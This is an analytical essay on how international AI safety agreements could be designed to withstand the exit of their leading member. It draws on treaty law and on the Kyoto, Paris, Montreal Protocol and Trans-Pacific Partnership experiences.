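# Designing AI Safety Agreements That Survive the Withdrawal of Their Largest Member

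## How states leave agreements and why the largest member matters

In an AI safety agreement, states or companies accept duties about how they develop and use advanced artificial intelligence. These duties might include a limit on the computing power used to train a model, tests before release, reports of dangerous incidents or inspections of data centres. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

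Only a handful of companies train frontier models. Most of the leading ones are in the United States, and China is the only other state close behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A single departure can therefore remove most of the activity that an agreement on frontier AI covers. If the United States left a treaty that capped the size of training runs, the cap would still bind many countries that had never come near it, and China, which would have to reconsider whether to keep complying.

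The largest member of an agreement is the state or company whose exit would remove most of what the agreement relies on. It need not be the biggest by population or wealth.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international institutions. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, class six of these as formal intergovernmental organisations. The country had previously left 18 such organisations in its history, and never more than two in a year. Across all countries, exits are uncommon and have not been rising. Their dataset records 387 withdrawals from such organisations between 1914 and 2022. Exits from treaties are also uncommon. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, reports that of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, only 191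 had ever lost a member by formal exit. The rate of exit matters less for an AI agreement, where one member's departure could take so much away, so low rates are a poor reason to rely on a standard withdrawal clause.

### What the largest member supplies

When the member that does most of the regulated activity leaves, the greatest loss is that the rules no longer cover that member's activity. The others cannot bring it back under the rules through payments or redrafting. The bargain also changes for the remaining members, since many of them accepted limits on the understanding that the departing member had accepted them too.

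Money is easier to replace. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans note in *Insuring the weak* that wealthy states pay most of the budget in many organisations, and that a withdrawal takes resources and staff with it. Helfer recounts that the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, used the loss of funds to press the remaining members to change course, and later rejoined both. But other members can make up a missing contribution if they care enough, and an inspectorate costs little compared with the data centres it would inspect.

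Many states join trade agreements for market access, and they accept obligations they dislike so they can sell to the largest economy. If that economy leaves, the remaining members lose that access but are still bound by the obligations. For AI, the nearest equivalent is access to advanced chips, cloud computing and the models themselves. A state that controls these can offer them as a reward for joining an agreement, and if it later leaves, it can offer them to countries that stay outside.

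When a member leaves, the others stop receiving new data about it, including reports, inspection results and sensor readings. They also lose any new data it would have collected about other members and shared. Old records keep some value, but they become outdated quickly in a field where leads are measured in months.

Enforcement is the ability to penalize violations through sanctions, export controls or diplomatic pressure. When the largest member leaves, the remaining members have less to threaten violators with, and the state they most want to restrain may be the one that left.

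An agreement rarely depends on all five equally. One that mainly pools research money could recover from losing its richest member within a budget cycle. A cap on training runs could have few runs left to govern after a withdrawal, even if its budget were intact.

### Departure without withdrawal

A member withdraws from an agreement by formally ending its own obligations. A state can also withhold its support in other ways, and its legal position differs in each case.

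| Conduct | Position of the state | What the other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Free of future duties once any notice period has run | Carry on among themselves, or leave too |
| Violation | Still a party, and in breach | Suspend or end the treaty if the breach is material |
| Suspension | Still a party, but some or all duties pause | Pause their own duties towards it and wait |
| Blocking from inside | A full member with its vote intact | Very little, where decisions need consensus |
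| Refusal to join | Never under the obligations | Go ahead if the treaty can take effect without it |

Withdrawing from a treaty and violating it have different consequences for the other members. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets general rules for other treaties, the other parties can respond to a material breach by unanimously agreeing to suspend or terminate the whole treaty. A single party can also suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. A lawful withdrawal gives the remaining members neither option. They still owe each other everything they owed before, which is frustrating for them individually but helps the agreement hold together.

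An organisation can also suspend a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 101 such cases between 1939 and 2022, and find that economically powerful countries are less likely to be suspended. So the members of an AI body probably could not count on suspending a dominant state that stayed in and obstructed. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, adds that states can disengage by withholding funds or not attending meetings. Neither triggers a notice period or any other formal step.

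### The default law

Negotiators can write almost any exit rule they like, and the Vienna Convention supplies rules for what they leave out. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Helfer treats as unsettled whether the convention's exit rules also bind states as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of consistent state practice.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 allows a state to withdraw only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

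The meaning of "nature" has never been settled. Helfer traces the wording to a compromise in the UN's International Law Commission, where Humphrey Waldock had proposed sorting treaties into lists. Under his proposal, a state could leave a treaty for technical or scientific co-operation, but a disarmament treaty would continue indefinitely. An AI safety agreement could plausibly go on either list. If its drafters said nothing about exit, the largest member would argue that the agreement was for scientific co-operation if it wanted to leave, and the other members would argue that it was a disarmament treaty.

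In practice, a state that wants to leave an agreement usually can. The United States left a protocol on consular disputes, apparently without giving any notice period, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no international organisation that has refused to let a member withdraw. North Korea was an exception. In 1997 it tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, but it failed and later resumed reporting under the covenant.

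Under Article 62, a party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke suggests that a limit on AI might meet this test if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The leading state's exit would create that situation, and the remaining members might try to use Article 62 to leave too. But parties that include a withdrawal clause have foreseen withdrawal, so this argument looks weak unless the text itself makes the leader's membership a condition.

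Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose through carrying out the treaty before then. The state still owes any unpaid dues and remains responsible for earlier breaches. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, for instance, the Inter-American Commission kept jurisdiction over complaints about what the state had done while still a party.

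For an AI agreement, Article 70 preserves little beyond responsibility for what a member did before it withdrew. A member that had concealed a dangerous training run would still be responsible for doing so, but it would have no duty to report the next one. It is less clear whether it would have to keep secret the test results that other members had shared with it, so careful drafters would settle that in the agreement itself.

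### Notice periods, supreme interests and thresholds

A notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and its legal effect. The most common lengths are six and twelve months. The obligations still bind every member during this period, including the state that is leaving. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

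Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how negotiators choose exit terms, using a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series. Sixty per cent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Notice periods were longer in treaties that addressed an enforcement problem, in which each party gains by cheating while the others comply. Waiting periods, the initial periods when no party may leave, were longer where a government might later go back on its own promise, which is a commitment problem.

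Limits on frontier AI look like an enforcement problem, since every developer would gain if its rivals slowed down and it did not. The pattern Koremenos and Nau describe suggests that agreements on such limits should require long notice before withdrawal. Finke proposes four months, which falls in the shortest third of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data.

Koremenos and Nau argue, as does Helfer, that a right to leave encourages states to join an agreement, even when the main danger is that one of them will use it. A government that cannot tell how a treaty will turn out is readier to sign, and to accept deeper commitments, if it can get out of a bad one. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the same reasoning for environmental treaties. An exit clause insures a state against changed conditions and the departure of others, while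 a long notice period makes it harder for any state to leave abruptly. Daßler and colleagues found a related pattern in organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common where a majority or weighted vote could overrule a member than where decisions needed unanimity, which suggests that weaker states ask for them as protection.

One drawback, Helfer points out, is that members who expect their partners to quit have less reason to invest in complying. The evidence also concerns how negotiators write exit clauses and doesn't show that a long notice period keeps a powerful state in. Most of the treaties in Koremenos and Nau's sample were bilateral. A bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves, so the sample offers little evidence about how a larger group fares after losing its leader.

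Arms control treaties often include a supreme-interests clause. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The leaving state had to describe the events, but it also judged whether they met that standard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause, and North Korea's use of it is still disputed. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. A rival's sudden advance in AI would easily meet such a test. The clause gives the other members a written explanation and some notice, but they should not expect it to stop a state from leaving.

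An entry-into-force threshold is the number or combined weight of members that must ratify before a treaty takes effect. Under Article 55, a treaty that later falls below its threshold continues unless its text provides otherwise. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if denunciations leave fewer than six parties. Some treaties, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, require named states to ratify. Helfer cites the jurist Mark Villiger's view that such a treaty would presumably terminate if a required state joined and then left. Making the leading AI power's ratification a condition of entry into force would therefore let it block the agreement at the start and perhaps end it later by withdrawing.

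### Obligations that outlast membership

A survival clause keeps some obligations binding on a member after it leaves. The best-known one is in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets foreign investors in energy projects take governments to arbitration. A state may leave on one year's notice, but the treaty continues for another 20 years to protect investments that existed when the state left. Romania gave notice on 22 May 2026, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), so its membership should end in May 2027 and its duties to existing investors in 2047.

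The clause became a serious obstacle when European governments decided that the treaty hampered their climate policy. A proposed reform would have cut the clause's duration to ten years for old investments and nine months for new ones, but Euronews (2023) reported that it failed as opposition grew among member states. The European Union then left as a body, effective 28 June 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

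Members of the Energy Charter Treaty had meanwhile found a partial way around its 20-year clause, which continues to protect existing investments after a state withdraws. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows some parties to a treaty to modify it among themselves, provided that they do not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), recommended using such a modification to neutralize the clause.

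The EU states called their agreement an interpretation. They initialled it in June 2024 (Belgian Foreign Ministry, 2024) and signed it on 18 February 2026. They agreed that the treaty's arbitration article gives no basis for a case within the EU (text reproduced in Transnational Dispute Management, 2026), so there is no right to arbitrate between them for the 20-year clause to prolong. The agreement has been in force for Germany since 25 June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

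According to Euronews, disputes inside the EU made up almost 75 per cent of all cases under the treaty, so the agreement covers most disputes. It cannot affect claims by investors from Japan or Switzerland, whose governments never signed it. A survival clause becomes weaker as fewer parties want to keep it. If the largest member of an AI agreement left together with its allies, they could cancel the surviving duties they owed one another, but not those they owed to the states that stayed.

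The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, has a survival clause that relies on a court instead of private claimants. Under Article 127, a withdrawal takes effect after a year. The state remains answerable for obligations that arose while it was a party, and its exit does not affect "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court".

The Philippines' withdrawal tested this. In February 2018 the court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The government gave notice of withdrawal the next month and left in March 2019. Judges authorised a full investigation only in September 2021, and limited it to conduct before the withdrawal took effect. Duterte's lawyers later argued that the authorisation came too late, because a preliminary examination did not count as consideration by the court.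 Pre-trial judges rejected the argument in October 2025.

Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila in March 2025, after he and his successor's government had fallen out, and he was taken to The Hague. Article 127 of the Rome Statute had allowed the case to continue for six years after the Philippines left the International Criminal Court, but the arrest still depended on a Philippine government that was willing to make it.

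## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without the United States

The United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, has left the Paris Agreement twice and has given notice to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Framework Convention, adopted in 1992, sets general aims and requires members to report their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member sets its own target. All three treaties are still in force, but the American absences changed what the other members were willing to do under them.

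### Kyoto's threshold and Russia's price

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised parties' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Small states could satisfy the first condition, and Iceland's ratification met it in May 2002, according to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. The emissions condition depended on a few large economies, whose shares the Kyoto conference had fixed in a table attached to its report.

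| Industrialised party | Share of 1990 emissions | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | Never |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | May 2002 |
| Russia | 17.4% | November 2004 |
| Japan | 8.5% | June 2002 |
| Canada | 3.3% | December 2002 |
| Australia | 2.1% | December 2007 |
| Others | About 8% | Mostly by 2003 |

The United States signed in 1998, but in March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, objecting that it set no targets for China and India. The remaining countries accounted for 63.9 per cent of the emissions, only 8.9 points above the 55 per cent needed for the protocol to take effect. Russia's share was almost twice that margin, so Russia could have blocked the protocol alone, but Japan's was slightly too small to do so. By 2004 the countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent, and only Russia or the United States could bring the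 total above 55.

Russia knew this, and stated when it ratified that the protocol "can enter into force only if the Russian Federation ratifies it", according to the declaration in the United Nations treaty records.

Russia's target was already generous. The country only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and the economic collapse of the 1990s had pushed them about a third lower. That left Russia with a large surplus of allowances to sell, although the American refusal had removed the most likely buyer. In late 2001 negotiators in Marrakesh nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, almost four years after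 Bush rejected it.

If Kyoto's threshold had been 65 per cent instead of 55, the American refusal would have kept the treaty from entering into force. This later happened to the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members could not reach their threshold without the United States. At 40 per cent, the other parties could have gone ahead without Russia and conceded less. An AI treaty with a threshold weighted by computing power would be in a worse position than Kyoto, because almost any demanding percentage would give the United States a veto.

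### Canada's exit and the second round of targets

Kyoto's first targets covered emissions from 2008 to 2012. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that compliance would require buying about C$14 billion of credits, and that a protocol without the United States and China could not work. Canada gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011 and left a year later, 16 days before the target period ended.

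Canada avoided the consequences of missing its five-year Kyoto target because it withdrew before the target fell due. Withdrawal would not have excused an earlier breach, so annual targets would have left Canada answerable for at least some of its excess emissions. An AI agreement that checked compliance only at the end of a long period would have the same weakness.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but declined targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Russia had reserved the right to do so when it ratified. Japan argued that it made no sense to extend a treaty that bound neither the United States nor China. The countries that accepted new targets, mainly in Europe, produced roughly 15 per cent of world emissions. The amendment containing those targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

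Kyoto survived the American refusal but shrank over the following decade. The refusal was only part of the reason, since China's growth would have made the original division between rich and poor countries hard to defend anyway. But Canada and Japan both cited the absence of the largest emitters as a reason for doing less.

### Two exits from Paris

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice, or later if the party chooses.

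Those delays covered nearly all of Donald Trump's first term. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, days before his election. He announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the next election. President Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle notes, after 107 days outside it.

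The three-year waiting period restarted when the United States rejoined and ended in February 2024, so it did not delay the second withdrawal. Trump's new notice reached the United Nations on 27 January 2025 and took effect on 27 January 2026, with almost three years of his term remaining, according to the formal notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). A waiting period can help a new agreement survive one hostile government, but after that only the notice period delays withdrawal, and a year is much shorter than a presidential term.

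Even during that year, the agreement required little. A party must have a target and report on it but is not obliged to meet it, so the administration could dismantle domestic climate policy before the exit took effect without clearly breaking the treaty.

### The exit from the climate convention

The memorandum of 7 January 2026 that ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies also covered the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). The memorandum did not itself end American membership of the convention. The government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, must still report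 its emissions, and can still revoke its notice.

It is unclear whether a president acting alone can lawfully withdraw the United States from the convention. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and the US Constitution sets out how the country enters treaties but not how it leaves them. The French policy institute IDDRI calls this a legal vacuum.

Returning would also be harder than it was in 2021. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to re-enter the convention first. Some American lawyers argue that the Senate's 1992 consent would still be valid. If they are wrong, re-entry would need a two-thirds vote of the Senate. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, doubts about the American commitment will probably last for the foreseeable future. Cottiero (2026), in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal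 from International Organizations*, adds that trust and influence will return more slowly than membership, partly because the State Department has closed offices and lost the staff who knew the work.

### Who replaced the American money

The convention's secretariat, which also serves the Paris Agreement, costs little to run. In June 2025, governments agreed on a core budget of 81.5 million euros for 2026 and 2027, enough for 201 posts (UNFCCC, *Administrative, financial and institutional matters*, 2025). ThePrint reported that this was 10 per cent more than in the previous two years. The American share was 22 per cent, or about 18 million euros. China's share rose from 15 to 20 per cent.

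Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, promised to cover the American share. Bloomberg had made a similar pledge of $4.5 million after Trump's earlier decision to leave the Paris Agreement, according to BusinessGreen's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $4.5m to help plug UNFCCC funding gap*. By the end of August 2026, the foundation had paid $12.05 million into the secretariat's fund for supplementary activities, about a third of the year's receipts and more than any government had given (UNFCCC, *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities*, 2026).

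The secretariat is still short of cash, though not only because of the United States. UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) shows that governments had yet to pay 24.3 million of the 41.1 million euros due that year, and that 148 parties had not paid in full. Late payment is common, and the core budget for the previous two years was eventually fully funded. The supplementary fund, which pays for much of the project work, had received only 60 per cent of its planned 215.6 million euros (UNFCCC, 2026). In November, Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026) described an open letter in which scientists warned of a funding crunch at the IPCC.

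No foundation could replace climate finance, the money that developed countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and cope with a changing climate. Most donors' pledges ran out in 2025. New pledges total $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Britain is the only major donor to have made a new multi-year pledge. Germany, France and Japan have not, and nobody expects one from the United States.

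These figures record promises rather than spending, so they may rise if the missing donors announce late. The American exit explains only part of the fall. Biden had promised about 11 billion dollars a year. Even if the earlier total included all of that, other governments would account for well over half of the drop. The experts Gabbatiss interviewed blamed conflict, tight budgets and the rise of the far right.

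The United States has meanwhile kept its influence over climate lending by staying in the World Bank, where it is the largest shareholder. IDDRI notes that the Treasury made continued membership conditional on the Bank's return to financing fossil fuels. In July 2026 the Bank dropped its target of devoting 45 per cent of its funding to climate, according to a *Q&A* by Gabbatiss (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that American pressure led to the decision.

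### Emissions data and the American states

The United States stopped reporting its emissions while it was still a party. In April 2025 it missed the deadline for its annual emissions inventory under the convention for the first time. The Environmental Protection Agency had already compiled the figures, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained them through a freedom of information request and published them. Later that year the government asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to remove American data from its annual report on emissions. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called that "obviously impossible", according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

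UNEP's 2026 report still covers American emissions. Researchers can estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and electricity statistics, which governments and companies collect for other reasons. These estimates will become less accurate if American data get worse, and in September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending mandatory reporting for most large industrial sources. Outsiders would find it much harder to reconstruct AI training runs, because no comparable public statistics exist.

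Some American states and cities have kept their own climate targets. About two dozen governors belong to the US Climate Alliance, which formed on the day Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement. Its members aim to cut emissions by at least half from 2005 levels by 2030. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that the former White House adviser Gina McCarthy led a group of 120 American officials and business leaders at COP31, the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey.

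U.S. states can regulate power plants and buildings, so their commitments preserve some emissions cuts. But they cannot join the Paris Agreement or vote at its meetings, and their pledges create no obligation to other countries. The federal government can also obstruct them. In April 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state climate laws, and the department soon sued several states.

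### Whether ambition fell

When the United States announced that it would leave the convention, the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that "all other nations are stepping forward together" (UNFCCC, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026). He was right about membership. The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, and Gelles and Friedman counted 197 nations at COP31.

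The Paris Agreement's record on effort is much less convincing. Around two-thirds of countries had submitted new targets by the time of UNEP's October 2026 report, whose foreword appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Meeting those targets in full would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, which would still overshoot 1.5°C of warming before returning to it, requires a 45 per cent cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

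*U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that UNEP now expects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries other than the United States keep their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. UNEP attributes part of the increase to the abandoned American pledge. That part arises because the world's second-largest emitter no longer has a target to count, and it would have occurred even if every other government had carried on as planned.

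Several of the Paris Agreement's remaining members did not carry on with their climate policies as planned. Gelles and Friedman report that the European Union softened its rules on petrol cars and methane, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Nepal's finance minister told them that other countries retreat when the United States does. But Britain and Japan continued with their plans, and most of the reversals have domestic explanations, such as fuel prices and elections. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

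Some evidence also points against a general collapse. Climate Resource (2026), a climate research company, found that the 2035 targets still imply a peak in global emissions this decade and remain broadly in line with countries' long-term goals. Harlan writes that emissions growth among the G20 economies slowed in 2025, with the United States as the main exception.

COP31 ended without an overall political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels, though the meeting adopted many routine decisions. Some participants had welcomed the absence of the United States, since American delegations under Trump had obstructed earlier talks, but the remaining members still could not agree. China, by far the largest emitter, had not tried to take over the leading role.

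The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that ambition fell. The American exit from the Paris Agreement removed a large pledge and a large donor, and it made retreat easier for governments that already wanted to retreat. Those governments did not leave, but leaving would have gained them little, because a government that sets its own target can lower its effort and remain a member in good standing. Canada had a reason to leave Kyoto, where its target was binding and missing it would have been expensive. Stable membership is therefore a poor measure of whether an agreement is working, and would be for an AI agreement in which each state chose its own safety measures.

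### Why the Montreal Protocol could punish outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Article 4 required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members later extended the import ban to listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it was complying with the treaty anyway.

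Under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and export markets in member countries, and the loss grew with each new member. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, is the usual example of a country that joined largely for this reason. The same rules would apply to a member that left, without any new decision to punish it. A fund that paid developing countries' conversion costs also made joining easier. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

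The Montreal Protocol's restrictions worked because they applied to a small number of traded substances. Relatively few companies made CFCs, customs officers could identify the chemicals and the listed products, and substitutes were becoming available. Members could cut off trade in the restricted substances at little cost to themselves.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The finished boards carried no usable trace of the solvent, and in 1993 the parties decided that a ban was not feasible. Carbon dioxide presents the same problem for almost every product. An importer can't tell from a steel beam how much coal was burned to make it, and has to rely on data from the factory. Because nearly all goods take energy to make, a full ban on trade with countries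 outside the Paris Agreement would also have ended most trade with the United States.

The European Union has tried a narrower approach with its carbon border levy, which since January 2026 has charged for the emissions from making imported steel, cement and a few other products. The charge depends on how the goods were made and what carbon price the producer has already paid. It does not rise if a country leaves the Paris Agreement, so the levy gives no state a direct reason to stay. The levy also causes resentment among countries that have stayed. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries complained about such trade measures at COP31.

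Advanced chips resemble CFCs more than carbon because few companies can make them, and some proposals for AI agreements include trade penalties for that reason. But the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions have never had to work against the treaty's largest member. The United States was the biggest producer of CFCs when the talks began, and it pushed for the treaty and supported the restrictions. The restrictions put pressure on smaller economies that needed access to the American and European markets. If the United States had stayed out, they would have cut members off from one of the world's largest markets.

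## The Pacific trade pact and World Trade Organization appeals without the United States

Twice in the past decade, governments have had to repair a trade arrangement after losing the support of the United States. In 2017 the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a pact among twelve countries, before it took effect. The United States stayed in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, but disabled the body that hears appeals. The other governments built replacements in under two years, and both are still attracting members.

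### A threshold that two countries could block

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership on 4 February 2016. Together they produced nearly 40 per cent of world GDP, according to The Diplomat's *TPP the ratification race is on* (2016).

Under Article 30.5 in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the pact would take effect 60 days after all twelve signatories had ratified it. If they had not all done so within two years of signing, six ratifications would be enough, provided that those six accounted for at least 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP in 2013.

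Under the second route, any country with more than 15 per cent of the group's GDP could block the pact alone. FFTC's *Trends after TPP agreement outline agreement* puts the American share at about 60 per cent and the Japanese share at about 17. No other signatory came near 15 per cent. Of the 85 per cent required, the other eleven countries could reach only about 40 without the United States and about 83 without Japan.

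The double veto was deliberate. Japan had proposed the 85 per cent figure, and Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that it would require both Japan and the United States to ratify. Japan was making painful concessions on farm imports and presumably did not want to be bound by them without access to the American market. Kyoto's threshold, by contrast, had left the other parties a way to go ahead without the United States.

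President Trump pulled the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, in his first week in office. The United States had signed the pact but never ratified it, so legally it was refusing to join, not withdrawing. This difference decided what happened to the pact, because the drafters had provided for the loss of their largest member only after the pact took effect. Under Article 30.6, a member could leave on six months' notice and the agreement would "remain in force for the remaining Parties", regardless of their share of GDP. If the United States had ratified and left a few years later, the pact would have continued without it.

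### How the other eleven rescued the pact

Japan led the effort to save the pact. It had by far the largest economy of the eleven remaining members, with over two-fifths of their combined GDP, and had already ratified the original agreement. Ministers met in Hanoi in May 2017 to discuss going ahead. VOV's *Ministers of 11 TPP member countries to meet in Hanoi* reported that Canada and Mexico were reluctant to irritate Trump because they were about to renegotiate their own trade agreement with the United States. A state that has left one agreement can still put pressure on its former partners through another.

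The eleven remaining countries wrote a new treaty that incorporates the old one, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). It has only seven articles and an annex, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*.

Article 1 incorporates the original agreement by reference, except for four technical articles on accession, entry into force, withdrawal and official languages. The negotiators therefore did not have to reopen a text that, with its tariff schedules, ran to thousands of pages.

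Article 2 suspends the provisions listed in the annex "until the Parties agree to end suspension of one or more of these provisions". The provisions remain in the treaty but have no effect. The United States had demanded most of them, and the other members had accepted them in return for access to the American market. The largest group covers intellectual property, including longer copyright terms, patent extensions and protection for the test data of new medicines. The annex also suspends some of foreign investors' rights to take governments to arbitration. Ministers agreed on 20 suspensions in Da Nang, Vietnam, in November 2017, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP texts show suspended IP provisions* (2017), but the final text had 22.

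Suspending these provisions was quicker than rewriting the chapters around them. It also left the United States a familiar text to come back to, but did not guarantee that the old terms would still be available. In January 2018 Trump suggested that he might return, and 25 senators urged him to. McLarty Associates' *TPP Update February 2018* (2018) warned that the members might not lift the suspensions even if the United States rejoined. It never has, so the suspensions have mainly helped the other members finish quickly.

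Article 3 replaced the old threshold with one that did not depend on GDP. The new agreement would take effect 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, had ratified it. With eleven signatories, either test required six ratifications, so the agreement could be stopped only if six countries declined to ratify it.

| | Original pact | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | February 2016, by 12 states | March 2018, by 11 states |
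| Ratifications needed | All 12 or, after two years, six with 85% of GDP | Six |
| States able to block the final threshold alone | United States, Japan | None |
| Entry into force | Never | 30 December 2018 |

Australia became the sixth country to ratify in October 2018 (Siripurapu, 2018, *TPP-11 to take effect by year’s end after six countries complete ratification*). The agreement took effect 23 months after Trump's decision, about half the time Kyoto needed after the American refusal. The low threshold mattered even among countries that wanted the deal. Vietnam joined within weeks, but Peru, Malaysia, Chile and Brunei did not complete their procedures until between 2021 and 2023. A rule requiring all eleven countries to ratify would have delayed the agreement by more than four years.

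The eleven could move this fast because they already had a fully negotiated text, and most of the American demands were separate clauses that they could suspend without affecting the rest. An AI agreement might be harder to separate in this way. If other states had signed mainly because the leading state promised to limit its own training runs, suspending the clauses that depended on that promise could leave very little in force.

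### New members and economic effects

Britain joined in December 2024, although the agreement did not take effect between Britain and Canada until 1 September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026). Britain's accession brought the membership back to twelve. On 27 November 2026, ministers in Hanoi opened accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, while talks with Uruguay were already under way. La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan* reports that China, Taiwan, Ecuador and Ukraine have also applied. The members must agree unanimously to admit anyone, and China and Taiwan have been waiting since 2021.

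Costa Rica substantially concluded its negotiations to join the pact in May 2026 and was due to sign in Hanoi, but President Laura Fernández shelved the plan on 28 October, according to La Nación's *Así reaccionaron países del Acuerdo Transpacífico tras la decisión de Costa Rica*. People involved in the process told La Nación anonymously that the government was worried about the 2028 municipal elections. They did not mention the absence of the United States in their account.

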